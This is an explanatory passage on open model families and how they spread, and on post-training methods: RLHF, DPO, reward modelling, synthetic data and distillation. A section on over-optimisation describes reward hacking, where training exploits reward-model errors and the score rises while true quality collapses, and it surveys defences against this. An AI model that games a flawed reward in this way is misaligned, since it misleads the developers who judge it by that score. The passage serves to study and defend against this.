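In the theory of Xu and colleagues, a developer sets a fee and decides how open to be, a company adapts the developer's model, and a rival developer arrives later. As the company learns to work with that family of models, staying becomes cheaper. Openness helps the company adapt the model, but published tools and settings can also make it easier to move to the rival. When the company learns little, the developer does best to be fully open, charge a high fee and accept that the company will leave. At moderate levels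 of learning, the developer restricts openness to keep the company, and at higher levels it lowers the fee and opens up again. Xu and colleagues do not estimate how much companies learn in practice. If they learn a lot, a family can keep attracting adaptations after a rival has caught up in quality.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) adds a regulator to the game between generalist and specialist. Weak safety rules that apply only to specialists can make the final product less safe, because the generalist can spend less on safety and rely on the specialists to reach the legal minimum.

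### Does the best model get the most variants?

Lambert and Brand divide the history of open language models since ChatGPT into three periods. Mistral 7B and Mixtral led at first, Meta's Llama 3 took over in 2024, and Chinese models took the lead after DeepSeek V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. They argue that users pick the best open model by default, so a small lead in performance can produce a large lead in adoption. Interconnects, the newsletter behind their report, also attributes the success of Chinese models mainly to their intelligence, and treats licences, sizes and documentation as secondary.

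The broad order of events fits this account, but the details fit less well. On Arena, where people vote between the answers of unnamed models, the best Chinese open model, DeepSeek V3, passed the best American one in December 2024. But few people fine-tuned DeepSeek V3, and Qwen's lasting rise as a base for fine-tuning had begun three months earlier, with Qwen 2.5. Arena's top scores may be the wrong measure, because a person with one graphics card compares only models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Qwen could have been the best at that size without leading overall.

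Models of similar size and quality can differ widely in downloads. Lambert and Brand divide a model's downloads at a given age by those of the tenth most downloaded model of its size class at the same age. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B scored slightly below MiniMax M2, from a Chinese company, on the intelligence index that Interconnects uses. After 180 days, GPT-OSS had 20 times the downloads of the tenth model in its class, while the later MiniMax M2.1 had fallen to 0.78 times after 90 days. The number of variants could follow a different pattern, but a small difference in test scores can hardly explain such a large gap in downloads.

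Llama is the best example of a base model that people kept fine-tuning after its use on OpenRouter declined. Its share of the text processed by OpenRouter's ten most-used open models fell from 37.4 percent in January 2025 to zero by August, as it dropped out of the top ten. Over roughly the following half-year, Llama still attracted about 10 percent of new derivatives, and so did Google's Gemma, although neither family had many new releases.

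### Rival explanations for Qwen's lead

The range of sizes is probably the strongest rival explanation. Qwen accounts for 44 percent of downloads of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and DeepSeek accounts for 47 percent of downloads of those with more than 250 billion. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, which take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each. Fine-tuning the model takes more memory than storing it, so few individuals can work with a model of that size.

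DeepSeek's own smaller models, which it made by training Qwen and Llama models on R1's outputs, support this explanation. By May 2026 one of these, a Qwen variant with 32 billion parameters, had 24.7 million downloads, almost as many as R1's 24.8 million. Part of DeepSeek's success therefore came through variants of Qwen. Several other Chinese developers, including Moonshot, MiniMax and Xiaomi, concentrated on large models in 2026, according to 华尔街见闻, while Qwen continued to cover many sizes.

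A large model family also gives developers more models to fine-tune. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that it had opened more than 460 Qwen models. Even by the company's own high count of 300,000 derivatives, the average is about 650 per model. A developer with three excellent models would need 100,000 variants of each to match that total.

Licences seem to matter less. Lambert and Brand attribute some of Llama 3's popularity to its permissive licence, and companies have good reason to care about the terms. But Gemma kept its share under a more restrictive licence, and FLUX.1-dev, the image generator with the most direct variants when Laufer and colleagues mapped Hugging Face, has a non-commercial licence. Many uploaders are individuals with nothing to sell, so a ban on commercial use may not deter them.

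Frequent releases help a family stay visible. According to Hugging Face's spring report, interest in an open model usually peaks almost immediately and lasts about six weeks on average, so a developer that stops releasing models should soon attract less interest. According to the summer report, as quoted by Constellation Research, launches are not the only driver of Qwen's growth, because new derivatives appeared at a steady rate for seven months. But overlapping bursts of interest in hundreds of models could also produce a steady rate. Llama's persistence is a better reason to doubt that release dates explain everything.

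A model family that is already popular has an advantage because software makers support it first, tutorials use it in their examples, and researchers choose it to compare their results with earlier work. Llama's survival is consistent with both this advantage and the learning in Xu and colleagues' theory, and upload counts cannot distinguish between them. Under either explanation, a family with an early lead in quality could keep attracting variants after losing that lead.

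Spam explains the spike in Qwen derivatives in June 2024, but it could explain Qwen's later lead only if it favoured Qwen month after month. Automated uploads might do so if many programs use Qwen by default, and the filter of more than five downloads is too low to exclude them. This possibility casts more doubt on the exact shares than on the ranking.

The history of a few model families is too little to show how much each cause contributed, because the causes often changed at the same time. A new Qwen generation, for example, typically brought better scores, a choice of sizes and prompt support from tool makers together. However, DeepSeek's large models had few variants despite being strong and widely used, so quality alone is not enough. Llama and Gemma attracted new variants even after better models had appeared, so a model does not have to be the best. One plausible explanation is that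 a model must be good for its size to attract attention, and that its size, tool support and familiarity then determine how many people build on it.

### Several products from one closed model

A company that owns a closed base model has a simpler reason to adapt it repeatedly. It has already paid for pretraining, so each additional product costs comparatively little. It also has nobody to bargain with. Laufer and colleagues call this a vertical monopoly, in which one owner chooses how much to invest in both the base model and its adaptation to maximise the combined profit.

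Xu and colleagues find that a combined firm adapts more and learns more, because it charges itself no fee and can share everything it knows about the model. The drawback is that it commits itself to its own model, even when a rival's would be cheaper to adapt. In their theory, combining raises profit and benefits consumers when the firm learns a lot from experience, but can lower profit and harm consumers when it learns little.

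The number of products a company offers does not show how many variants it has made, because several products can run on the same variant. Alibaba offers its closed flagship, Qwen4-Max, through an API and in the apps Qwen Studio, QwenWork and Qoder (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). All of these could run the same weights with different instructions and tools, just as Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share one model.

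### The first variants of Qwen 4

Alibaba gives away the model sizes that most people can fine-tune and keeps more control over the largest. In August 2026, it released Qwen3.8-27B under Apache 2.0 but put limits in the licence of the larger Max model, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B* (2026). On 16 November, it launched Qwen4-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters. 钛媒体's *阿里正式发布Qwen4* reported that small and medium-sized models in the series would follow with open weights.

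The first open model, Qwen4-35B-A3B, appeared on 4 December under Apache 2.0. Its earliest known variants are compressed copies. Qwen published one in FP8, an 8-bit number format. Unsloth, which thanks the Qwen team for "day zero access" in *Qwen4 35B-A3B*, offers copies at 1 to 8 bits per weight, which need about 10 to 40 gigabytes of memory. It is too early for a meaningful count of fine-tunes. Making one takes little expertise, since Qwen's Hugging Face page for the model includes a prompt that users can give a coding agent to fine-tune the model on their data and upload the result.

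These fine-tunes will not start from a base model in the strict sense. TechNode reports that developers can choose among four levels of reasoning effort or switch reasoning off, so Alibaba must have already done substantial post-training.

Qwen 4 offers a partial test of the rival explanations because Alibaba has released open weights for only one size so far. If Qwen4-35B-A3B quickly attracts far more fine-tunes than other models of its size, the reason is probably its quality or the Qwen name. If most Qwen 4 fine-tunes appear only after Alibaba releases smaller models, that would support the explanation based on size.

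## How preference tuning changes a base model

People can often judge which of two answers is better more easily than they can write a good answer themselves, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). That is an advantage of preference tuning over SFT. RLHF usually starts from a model that has already been through SFT and has four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to each prompt.
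2. People compare the answers.
3. A reward model learns to predict their choices.
4. The main model trains to score well with the reward model, and pays a penalty for moving away from its starting point.

### Turning comparisons into scores

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used these steps to make InstructGPT from GPT-3. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers for SFT and then ranked four to nine of the model's own answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, so ranking was quicker than comparing the pairs one at a time. The SFT data covered about 13,000 prompts and the rankings about 33,000.

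A reward model turns such comparisons into scores with the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are two answers, r(x, y) is the score of answer y, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) turns any number into a probability. If two answers have equal scores, each wins half the time. An answer that scores 1 point higher than the other wins 73 percent of the time, and one that scores 2 points higher wins 88 percent of the time. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change them.

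Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. With y_w for the answer that won and y_l for the one that lost, the loss on each pair is

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

This comes to 0.31 if the reward model puts the winner ahead by 1, and 1.31 if it puts the winner behind by 1.

OpenAI's reward model had 6 billion parameters. In a separate test, Ouyang and colleagues split the labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models correctly predicted 72.4 percent of the choices made by labellers in the training groups and 69.6 percent of those made by the group left out. Two labellers agreed about 73 percent of the time, so a reward model predicted a labeller's choice about as well as another labeller's choice did.

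### Reward minus a penalty

The last step of RLHF looks for the model π that maximises

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y to prompt x, and π_ref(y | x) is the same probability under the starting model. The average runs over the prompts and over the answers that π writes. β is a positive number that sets the price of leaving the starting model. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model has moved:

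KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

The sum runs over all possible answers to a prompt, and training averages the result over prompts. The sum is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as π gives more probability to answers that the starting model rarely gave. The penalty keeps the model's answers similar to those used to train the reward model.

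OpenAI used proximal policy optimization (PPO). The model writes an answer, and the reward model scores it. The training program subtracts the penalty from the score, then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, while limiting the size of each adjustment. This stage used 31,000 prompts and no new human labels. RLHF alone lowered GPT-3's scores on some standard language tests, so the team mixed ordinary pretraining text into the updates, which recovered much of the loss.

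Labellers preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time, or 71 percent if GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. SFT accounts for part of this gain, since labellers also preferred the SFT model to GPT-3, but they preferred the RLHF model to both. On tasks that should rely only on a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. It did not do significantly better than GPT-3 on two tests of social bias. Ouyang and colleagues say the training aligned InstructGPT with the preferences of their labellers and researchers, not with human values in general.

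### Two variants from one starting model

The best possible π has an exact formula:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each answer's new probability is therefore proportional to its old one times exp(r/β). To see why this is the best, solve the formula for r(x, y) and put the result into the objective. For any one prompt, the objective becomes

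β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

Z(x) does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only if the two models are identical, so the maximum is at π = π*.

Suppose the starting model gives answer A with probability 0.6 and answer B with probability 0.4, and β is 0.5. One developer's reward model gives B a score of 1 and A a score of 0. Then exp(1/0.5) = 7.39, and B's share becomes

0.4 × 7.39 / (0.4 × 7.39 + 0.6) = 0.83

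Another developer takes the same model and the same β but rewards A by 1 and B by 0. B's share is now

0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 7.39) = 0.08

Two variants were tuned identically except for the judge's preferences, and one gives answer B about 83 percent of the time while the other gives it about 8 percent of the time.

The first developer's model stops at 83 percent because any further increase would add more penalty than reward. Its reward is 0.83 and its penalty 0.20, for a total of 0.63. Always answering B would earn a reward of 1 but a penalty of 0.46, for a total of 0.54, and leaving the model unchanged would give a total of 0.40. With β at 5, B would rise only to 45 percent, and with β at 0.1 it would exceed 99.9 percent.

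### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov and colleagues used this formula to remove the separate reward model. Solving it for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real language model, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and β log Z(x) is the same in both, so it cancels. Putting the rest into the reward model's loss, with the model in training in place of π*, gives the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO):

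loss = −log σ(β log[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)])

The developer can train the language model directly on a fixed set of pairs of answers, without sampling any answers during training. Each update makes the winning answer more likely and the losing one less likely, and the update is larger for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

In the example, the first variant raised the odds of B over A from 0.67 to 4.93, a factor of 7.39. The natural logarithm of 7.39 is 2, and β times 2 is 1, which is B's lead in reward. If judges picked B in 73 percent of comparisons, DPO would reach its lowest loss at this variant. If they picked B every time, the loss would keep falling as B's probability approached 100 percent, and β would no longer stop the model at any particular point. This can easily happen when each pair in the data has only one verdict.

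With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones about 61 percent of the time, and PPO's did so about 57 percent of the time. People who compared DPO's summaries directly with PPO's chose DPO's 58 percent of the time. These models had at most 6 billion parameters, but DPO has since become a common stage in much larger pipelines. To imitate realistic post-training, *WildTrace* (Zhang, Liu and Wei, 2026) tuned an Olmo 3 base model with SFT, then on 260,000 preference pairs, and then with reinforcement learning.

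### How far real training follows the formula

An answer with a starting probability of zero stays at zero, because multiplying zero by any reward factor still gives zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, derives this from the KL penalty, which would be infinite if the answer gained any probability. A real language model almost never gives any text a probability of exactly zero, but very rare answers are nearly as hard to reach. With β at 0.5 and a reward lead of 1, an answer that starts at one in a billion ends at about seven in a billion. PPO will probably never sample it for the reward model to score. SFT can make such an answer more likely because the text comes from a source other than the model being trained.

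The formula also treats every answer to every prompt as separately adjustable. A real model produces all its answers with the same weights, so rewarding a short answer to one question can shorten its answers to others. Sharing weights makes the outcome less predictable than the formula suggests, but it is also why preference tuning works on new prompts. For example, InstructGPT sometimes followed instructions in other languages, although more than 96 percent of its training data was in English.

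PPO doesn't always find the optimum either. Rafailov and colleagues trained models to continue film reviews in a positive tone and used a sentiment classifier as the true reward, so they could measure how much reward each method gained for a given KL divergence. PPO gained less than DPO, even when it trained on the classifier's scores. The formula is a good guide to the direction of a change and the role of β, but a developer can't use it to calculate what a particular training run will produce.

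### Fresh answers or fixed pairs

If a model can learn only from sampled answers, their source and age matter. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) varied the answers' age while tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 user prompts. For DPO, a reward model picked the best and worst of the model's answers to make each pair. The offline run used answers from the starting model throughout, while the other runs replaced them with answers from the current model at regular intervals.

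AlpacaEval uses a GPT-4 model to compare answers with reference answers, and corrects the score for length. The starting model had a win rate of 27.3 percent, which offline DPO raised to 53.2 percent. Generating new answers at every training step raised it to 83.1 percent, and generating them every ten steps raised it to 81.6 percent. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a relative of PPO that compares each answer's score with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt, reached 75.2 percent. Training on newer answers also beat offline DPO on mathematics problems with checkable solutions, but by a smaller margin, and answers up to 100 steps old worked as well as new ones. Offline DPO probably does worse because its answer pairs contain mistakes the model has stopped making and none of its new ones.

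Zhang (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, credits much of the advantage of repeated DPO to the explicit preference model that judges the new answers, which ordinary DPO lacks. This difference may explain many published comparisons, but probably not the one by Lanchantin and colleagues, whose offline run also used a reward model to rank its answers.

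Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, compared response pairs from a public dataset with pairs that each model wrote itself, using the same preference model to judge both. The table gives AlpacaEval win rates (%) after one round of DPO.

| Model | Before | Public pairs | Its own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 |
| Zephyr, after SFT only | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 |
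| Phi-2 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 |

Llama gained three times as much from its own answers as from the public pairs, Zephyr gained less than half as much, and Phi-2 got worse. After a first round on the public pairs, however, Zephyr reached 33.3 percent with a round on its own answers, against 23.8 percent with a second round on public pairs. Sun and colleagues conclude that a model first needs varied answers, to learn what the judge prefers, and later needs good ones. This fits the formula, because a weak model's own samples contain few answers worth reinforcing. Lanchantin and colleagues started from a model that Meta had already tuned extensively, so their result is weak evidence about a model fresh from pretraining. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) warns that relying too much on a model's own answers can make DPO unstable.

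### Over-optimising a reward model

A reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons, so some of its scores are wrong. Training seeks out high scores, including those that are high by mistake. Add to the earlier example a nonsense answer C, which the starting model gives once in a thousand times, with A at 59.9 percent and B at 40. B is truly worth 1 and the others nothing, but the reward model mistakenly gives C a score of 5. The formula then gives these results:

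| β | A | B | C | Average score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| starting model | 59.9% | 40% | 0.1% | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 47% | 52% | 1% | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 33% | 59% | 8% | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 2% | 12% | 86% | 4.42 | 0.12 |

As β falls, the reward model's score keeps rising, while the true value rises at first and then collapses. A developer who watched only the score would think the model trained with the lowest β was the best.

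*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured this pattern in language models. Human labels in the necessary numbers would have cost too much, so a "gold" reward model stood in for people and labelled the data for other reward models. Optimising against those first raised the gold score and then lowered it. The same thing happens with DPO and related methods, although they have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted their win rates with the curve that the earlier work had used for RLHF:

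R(d) = d(a − b log d), where d = √KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The constants a and b depend on the model and the data. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the evidence for the rise and fall is stronger than the evidence for the exact curve.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a given amount of preference data lets a model move. In their theory, the best achievable gain is roughly proportional to

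√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once K reaches about log M, moving further brings no more real gain and risks exploiting the reward model's errors. More data helps only slowly. By this formula, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by about 40 percent.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction about data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest reward model, with noise-free labels, the predicted curve explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the peak gain. A straight line in M explained only 57.1 percent, but plain log M explained 99.0 percent, so the experiment gives strong evidence of slowly diminishing returns but weak evidence for the square root. They also selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a model on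 the rewards, so they tested the ideal optimum more than the behaviour of PPO.

### Defences

Raising β is the simplest defence, and it works in the example. But it also holds back good changes, because the penalty depends on how unusual an answer was before tuning, regardless of whether the reward model is wrong about it. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) objects that a model under a KL penalty still maximises a flawed reward, only within a smaller range. It also notes that some recent large training runs succeeded without a KL penalty. Those runs trained reasoning, partly with rules that check the answer, so they are weak evidence that RLHF with a learned reward model can work without the penalty.

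Another approach is to train several reward models and distrust answers on which they disagree. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes combining their scores by taking the average, the lowest, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. If a second reward model gave answer C a score of 0, the lowest-score rule would remove its advantage. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) adapts this rule to DPO. Using several reward models fails if all the reward models make the same mistake, and *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) warns that using different models or random starting points does not guarantee different errors.

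Developers can also correct the reward model during training. InstructGPT's procedure allowed them to collect new comparisons of the latest model's answers, though most of the comparison data came from the SFT models. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes small, repeated updates to the reward model that use information from inside the model being trained.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) instead replaces π_ref with the current model at intervals during training, so the penalty keeps later versions near a region where the reward model has worked so far. This did better than a fixed or steadily falling β in tests that included a summarisation model with one billion parameters. Resetting π_ref would not help if the model had already begun to exploit an error in the reward model.

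### RLHF without new human labels

The term RLHF now covers training for which the developer collected no human feedback. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Amazon tuned GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open base model with 106 billion parameters. The team calls the last stage RLHF but defines it as reinforcement learning against a learned reward model. It downloaded an existing reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, and used 75,815 prompts from a public preference dataset while ignoring the human labels. Any human preferences in this stage came from the training of the reward model, which, judging by its name, is itself a variant of a Qwen model.

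Chang and colleagues chose GRPO over DPO so that the reward would apply to the model's own answers. They ran this stage last to limit the model's time to exploit the reward model, and lowered the scores of overlong answers. On Arena-Hard v2, where another model judges the answers, the win rate rose from 83.1 to 89.1 percent on hard prompts and from 38.6 to 53.0 percent on creative writing. Other prompt sets worked badly. With one, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse.

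Even after this stage, Rufus-Air trailed GLM-4.5-Air, the original developer's variant of the same base, on creative writing (where GLM-4.5-Air scored 60.3 percent), but led it on hard prompts by 89.1 to 55.0. Some developers have also dropped the learned reward model. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gets its rewards from written criteria, a general-purpose model as judge and small checking programs. A team can therefore preference-tune an open model without hiring labellers.

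## Synthetic data, or training examples written by models

For the SFT stage of Rufus-Air, a variant of GLM-4.5-Air-Base, Chang and colleagues at Amazon took 9.01 million examples from 17 public datasets. They did not pay anyone to write example answers either. At least nine of the datasets contain text written by other models, including DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS and several versions of Qwen, so Rufus-Air learned part of its behaviour from models other than its base.

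### What the model writes

A model can write almost any part of a training example, including the prompt. *Smaller Language Models Are Better Instruction Evolvers* (2024) includes a template for generating 50 instructions about the format of an answer, limited to those that a Python function could check. The template gives "Respond with a metaphor in every sentence" as an example of what to avoid.

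More often a model writes the answers, and the prompts come from users, textbooks or earlier datasets. A reasoning trace is a longer answer in which the model works through a problem before giving its result. Checking the result doesn't fully check the trace, because wrong steps sometimes lead to a correct result.

A model can produce pretraining data by rewriting existing documents, for example by turning a web page into questions and answers. The facts come from the page, so the output depends less on what the model memorized in its own training. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a 400-billion-parameter open model whose 17 trillion tokens of pretraining text mixed curated web pages with synthetic data. The *Olmo 3* team deliberately included instructions and reasoning traces in midtraining, so even the base model had been trained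 on worked answers before SFT began.

Finally, models can write pairs of better and worse answers for preference tuning. Unlike an SFT example, the better answer in a pair doesn't have to be one that the student should copy.

### Self-Instruct and Alpaca

In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 write its own training data. They began with a pool of 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written, each with one example. At each step, they showed GPT-3 eight instructions from the pool, six written by people and two by the model, and prompted it to write more. GPT-3 then wrote inputs and answers for the new instructions.

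For classification tasks, the program prompted GPT-3 to write the answer before the input. When GPT-3 wrote the input first, it tended to produce only inputs with the same answer. For example, when prompted for sentences to test a grammar checker, it usually wrote grammatical ones.

The result was 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples. One of the researchers checked 200 examples and found that 92 percent of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58 percent of the answers were acceptable. Every part was valid in 54 percent of the examples.

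Training on this flawed data still improved GPT-3. On 119 unfamiliar tasks, its score for overlap with reference answers rose from 6.8 to 39.9. An early InstructGPT, trained on human-written data, scored 40.8. GPT-3 is unlikely to have learned many new facts from its own text, so most of the gain probably came from learning to answer and then stop. Untuned models ramble, which greatly lowers this kind of score.

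In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) started from the same 175 tasks but had a stronger teacher model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, write 52,000 instructions and answers. They then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on this data, which cost less than $500 to generate. The training took three hours on eight graphics processors and cost less than $100.

In a blind comparison, five of the students involved preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and that of its teacher, text-davinci-003, 89 times. With so few comparisons, the true share Alpaca would win could easily be from 43 to 58 percent, and the test covered only single requests such as writing an email. Alpaca also acquired some of its teacher's traits, including short answers. It made things up even more noticeably than its teacher did, for example wrongly naming Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania.

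Meta released LLaMA without instruction tuning, which Willison called its biggest weakness in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*. "As soon as the LLaMA model came out, the race was on," Douwe Kiela, an adjunct professor at Stanford, said in The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023). The Stanford group that made Alpaca showed that a university team could fix this weakness for under $600, and it published the data and code.

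Others soon changed the data, the model size or the training method. The makers of Vicuna fine-tuned a larger LLaMA on conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. *Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, gives the training cost as $300. Koala's makers also used dialogues with closed chat models. The best Guanaco model took 24 hours to train on one graphics processor. *Survey of different Large Language Model Architectures* (2024) lists Alpaca-LoRA, which used an adapter, and two Chinese-language LoRA variants, Chinese-Vicuna and Luotuo.

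Among these models, Guanaco reached 99.3 percent of ChatGPT's performance on one benchmark, and Vicuna reached more than 90 percent with GPT-4 as the judge. Answers that read well score highly on such tests, and fluent writing is the easiest thing for a model to copy from its teacher model.

### From prompts to a finished dataset

By 2025, developers were checking and selecting model-written answers much more thoroughly. The coding data in *Olmo 3* are a good example.

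The team began with programming problems from several public collections. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from the Qwen family, wrote up to 16 solutions to each. GPT-4.1 wrote test cases, and a program ran every solution against them and discarded those that failed. This produced about 467,000 of the 2.27 million examples for the SFT stage of the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model.

Sampling several answers recovers problems that the teacher seldom solves. If it solves a problem 5 percent of the time, the chance of at least one correct solution in 16 attempts is

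1 − 0.95¹⁶ = 0.56

If a teacher model attempts each problem 16 times, it will produce an average of 0.8 correct solutions to a problem it solves 5 percent of the time, and 14.4 to a problem it solves 90 percent of the time. A developer who keeps every correct solution will therefore train mostly on easy problems, unless they limit the number kept per problem.

The next filters have little to do with correctness. The Olmo team removed unfinished traces, excessive repetition, answers that mentioned other model developers, and text with many Chinese characters or Chinese political values. Without these filters, a variant can learn its teacher's name and opinions along with its skills. The team also removed topics that made no sense for a text model, such as requests for pictures.

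Datasets differ in what they count as a duplicate. Wang and colleagues wanted variety, so they rejected any new instruction whose wording overlapped too much with one already in the pool. The Olmo team repeated many prompts, each time with a different answer, so that the model would see several ways to solve the same problem.

Developers also have to remove test questions from the training data, or the model's benchmark scores will partly measure memorization. Chang and colleagues took about 20 eight-word phrases from each question in ten benchmarks and dropped any training example that contained at least half of the phrases from one question. This removed 3,529 examples, 3,321 of them from one synthetic collection of computer-terminal tasks. The search also flagged 11,874 examples for a software benchmark, but the team kept them because they shared only standard testing code with the benchmark.

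For mathematics and science tests, Chang and colleagues searched every eight-word phrase and also looked for passages with a similar meaning. The phrase search found 26 contaminated pairs of training examples and test questions. The search by meaning, followed by a manual check, found another 42, so phrase matching alone would have missed most of the confirmed leaks. In total, the team removed 4,187 examples, less than 0.05 percent of the data.

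The last step is to decide how much of each kind of data to use. The Olmo team trained a model on 100,000 basic reasoning examples, then trained other models on the same examples plus up to 100,000 from one other source each. Adding exercises in following precise instructions raised the score on IFEval, which tests that skill, from 35.7 to 70.4, but lowered a coding score from 35.4 to 25.0. Adding a set of checked reasoning problems raised both scores. Most sources improved some skills and harmed others, so two developers with the same base model and the same data can make quite different variants by changing the proportions.

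### Reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1

Self-Instruct's answers averaged 19 words, while the examples DeepSeek used to fine-tune six Qwen and Llama models averaged 5,355 tokens. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) counts 804,745 of these examples: 395,285 for mathematics, 211,129 for code, 20,519 for science and logic, and 177,812 for general requests. The full set comes to about 4.3 billion tokens.

About 600,000 of the examples were reasoning problems. An earlier version of R1, which had been through one stage of reinforcement learning, wrote several answers to each problem, and DeepSeek kept only the correct ones. Where a simple rule could not check an answer, DeepSeek-V3 compared it with a known solution. DeepSeek also removed traces that mixed languages or were hard to read. For the remaining examples, it partly reused data from DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek then used the full set as SFT data for R1 itself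 and to teach the six smaller models.

The smaller models received only SFT. AIME is an American mathematics contest for secondary-school students, GPQA Diamond consists of hard science questions, and LiveCodeBench tests programming. Each score is the percentage of correct answers on a single attempt.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
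| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 7B, distilled | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama 8B, distilled | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen 14B, distilled | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama 70B, distilled | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |

R1 scored 79.8 on AIME 2024, so the 32-billion-parameter student came close to its 671-billion-parameter teacher. The smallest student beat GPT-4o on the contest but scored well below it on science questions and programming. Training on traces can teach a small model to work through contest problems, but it does not give the small model all of a larger model's knowledge.

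AIME 2024 scores may also overstate the students' ability. Chang and colleagues found that its problems made up most of the leaked mathematics questions in the public data they screened. In the *Olmo 3* team's tests, the distilled 32B model scored 70.3 on the 2024 contest and 56.3 on the 2025 one. Several other models also did worse on the 2025 problems, so part of the drop is probably due to harder questions.

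The last row of the table shows the alternative to distillation. DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-32B-Base with reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science for more than 10,000 steps, without any traces from R1. The resulting model did worse than the distilled model on every test, probably because, as in RLHF, a model has to produce a good answer before training can reinforce it, whereas a teacher's traces contain solutions that a smaller model might never find.

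Distillation also took little compute. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, one pass through the 4.3 billion tokens takes a 32-billion-parameter model about 8 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly one eight-thousandth of the pretraining run in the earlier example. That figure excludes the compute used to make R1, so the experiment shows that distillation is the better choice for someone who already has a good teacher. DeepSeek concluded that surpassing human intelligence may still take more powerful base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

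### Learning from the difference between two answers

SFT on a teacher's answers usually pulls the student towards the teacher's level, which doesn't help a student that is already better. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose that a pair of weak answers can still improve a stronger model, because the model can learn from the delta, the difference in quality between the two.

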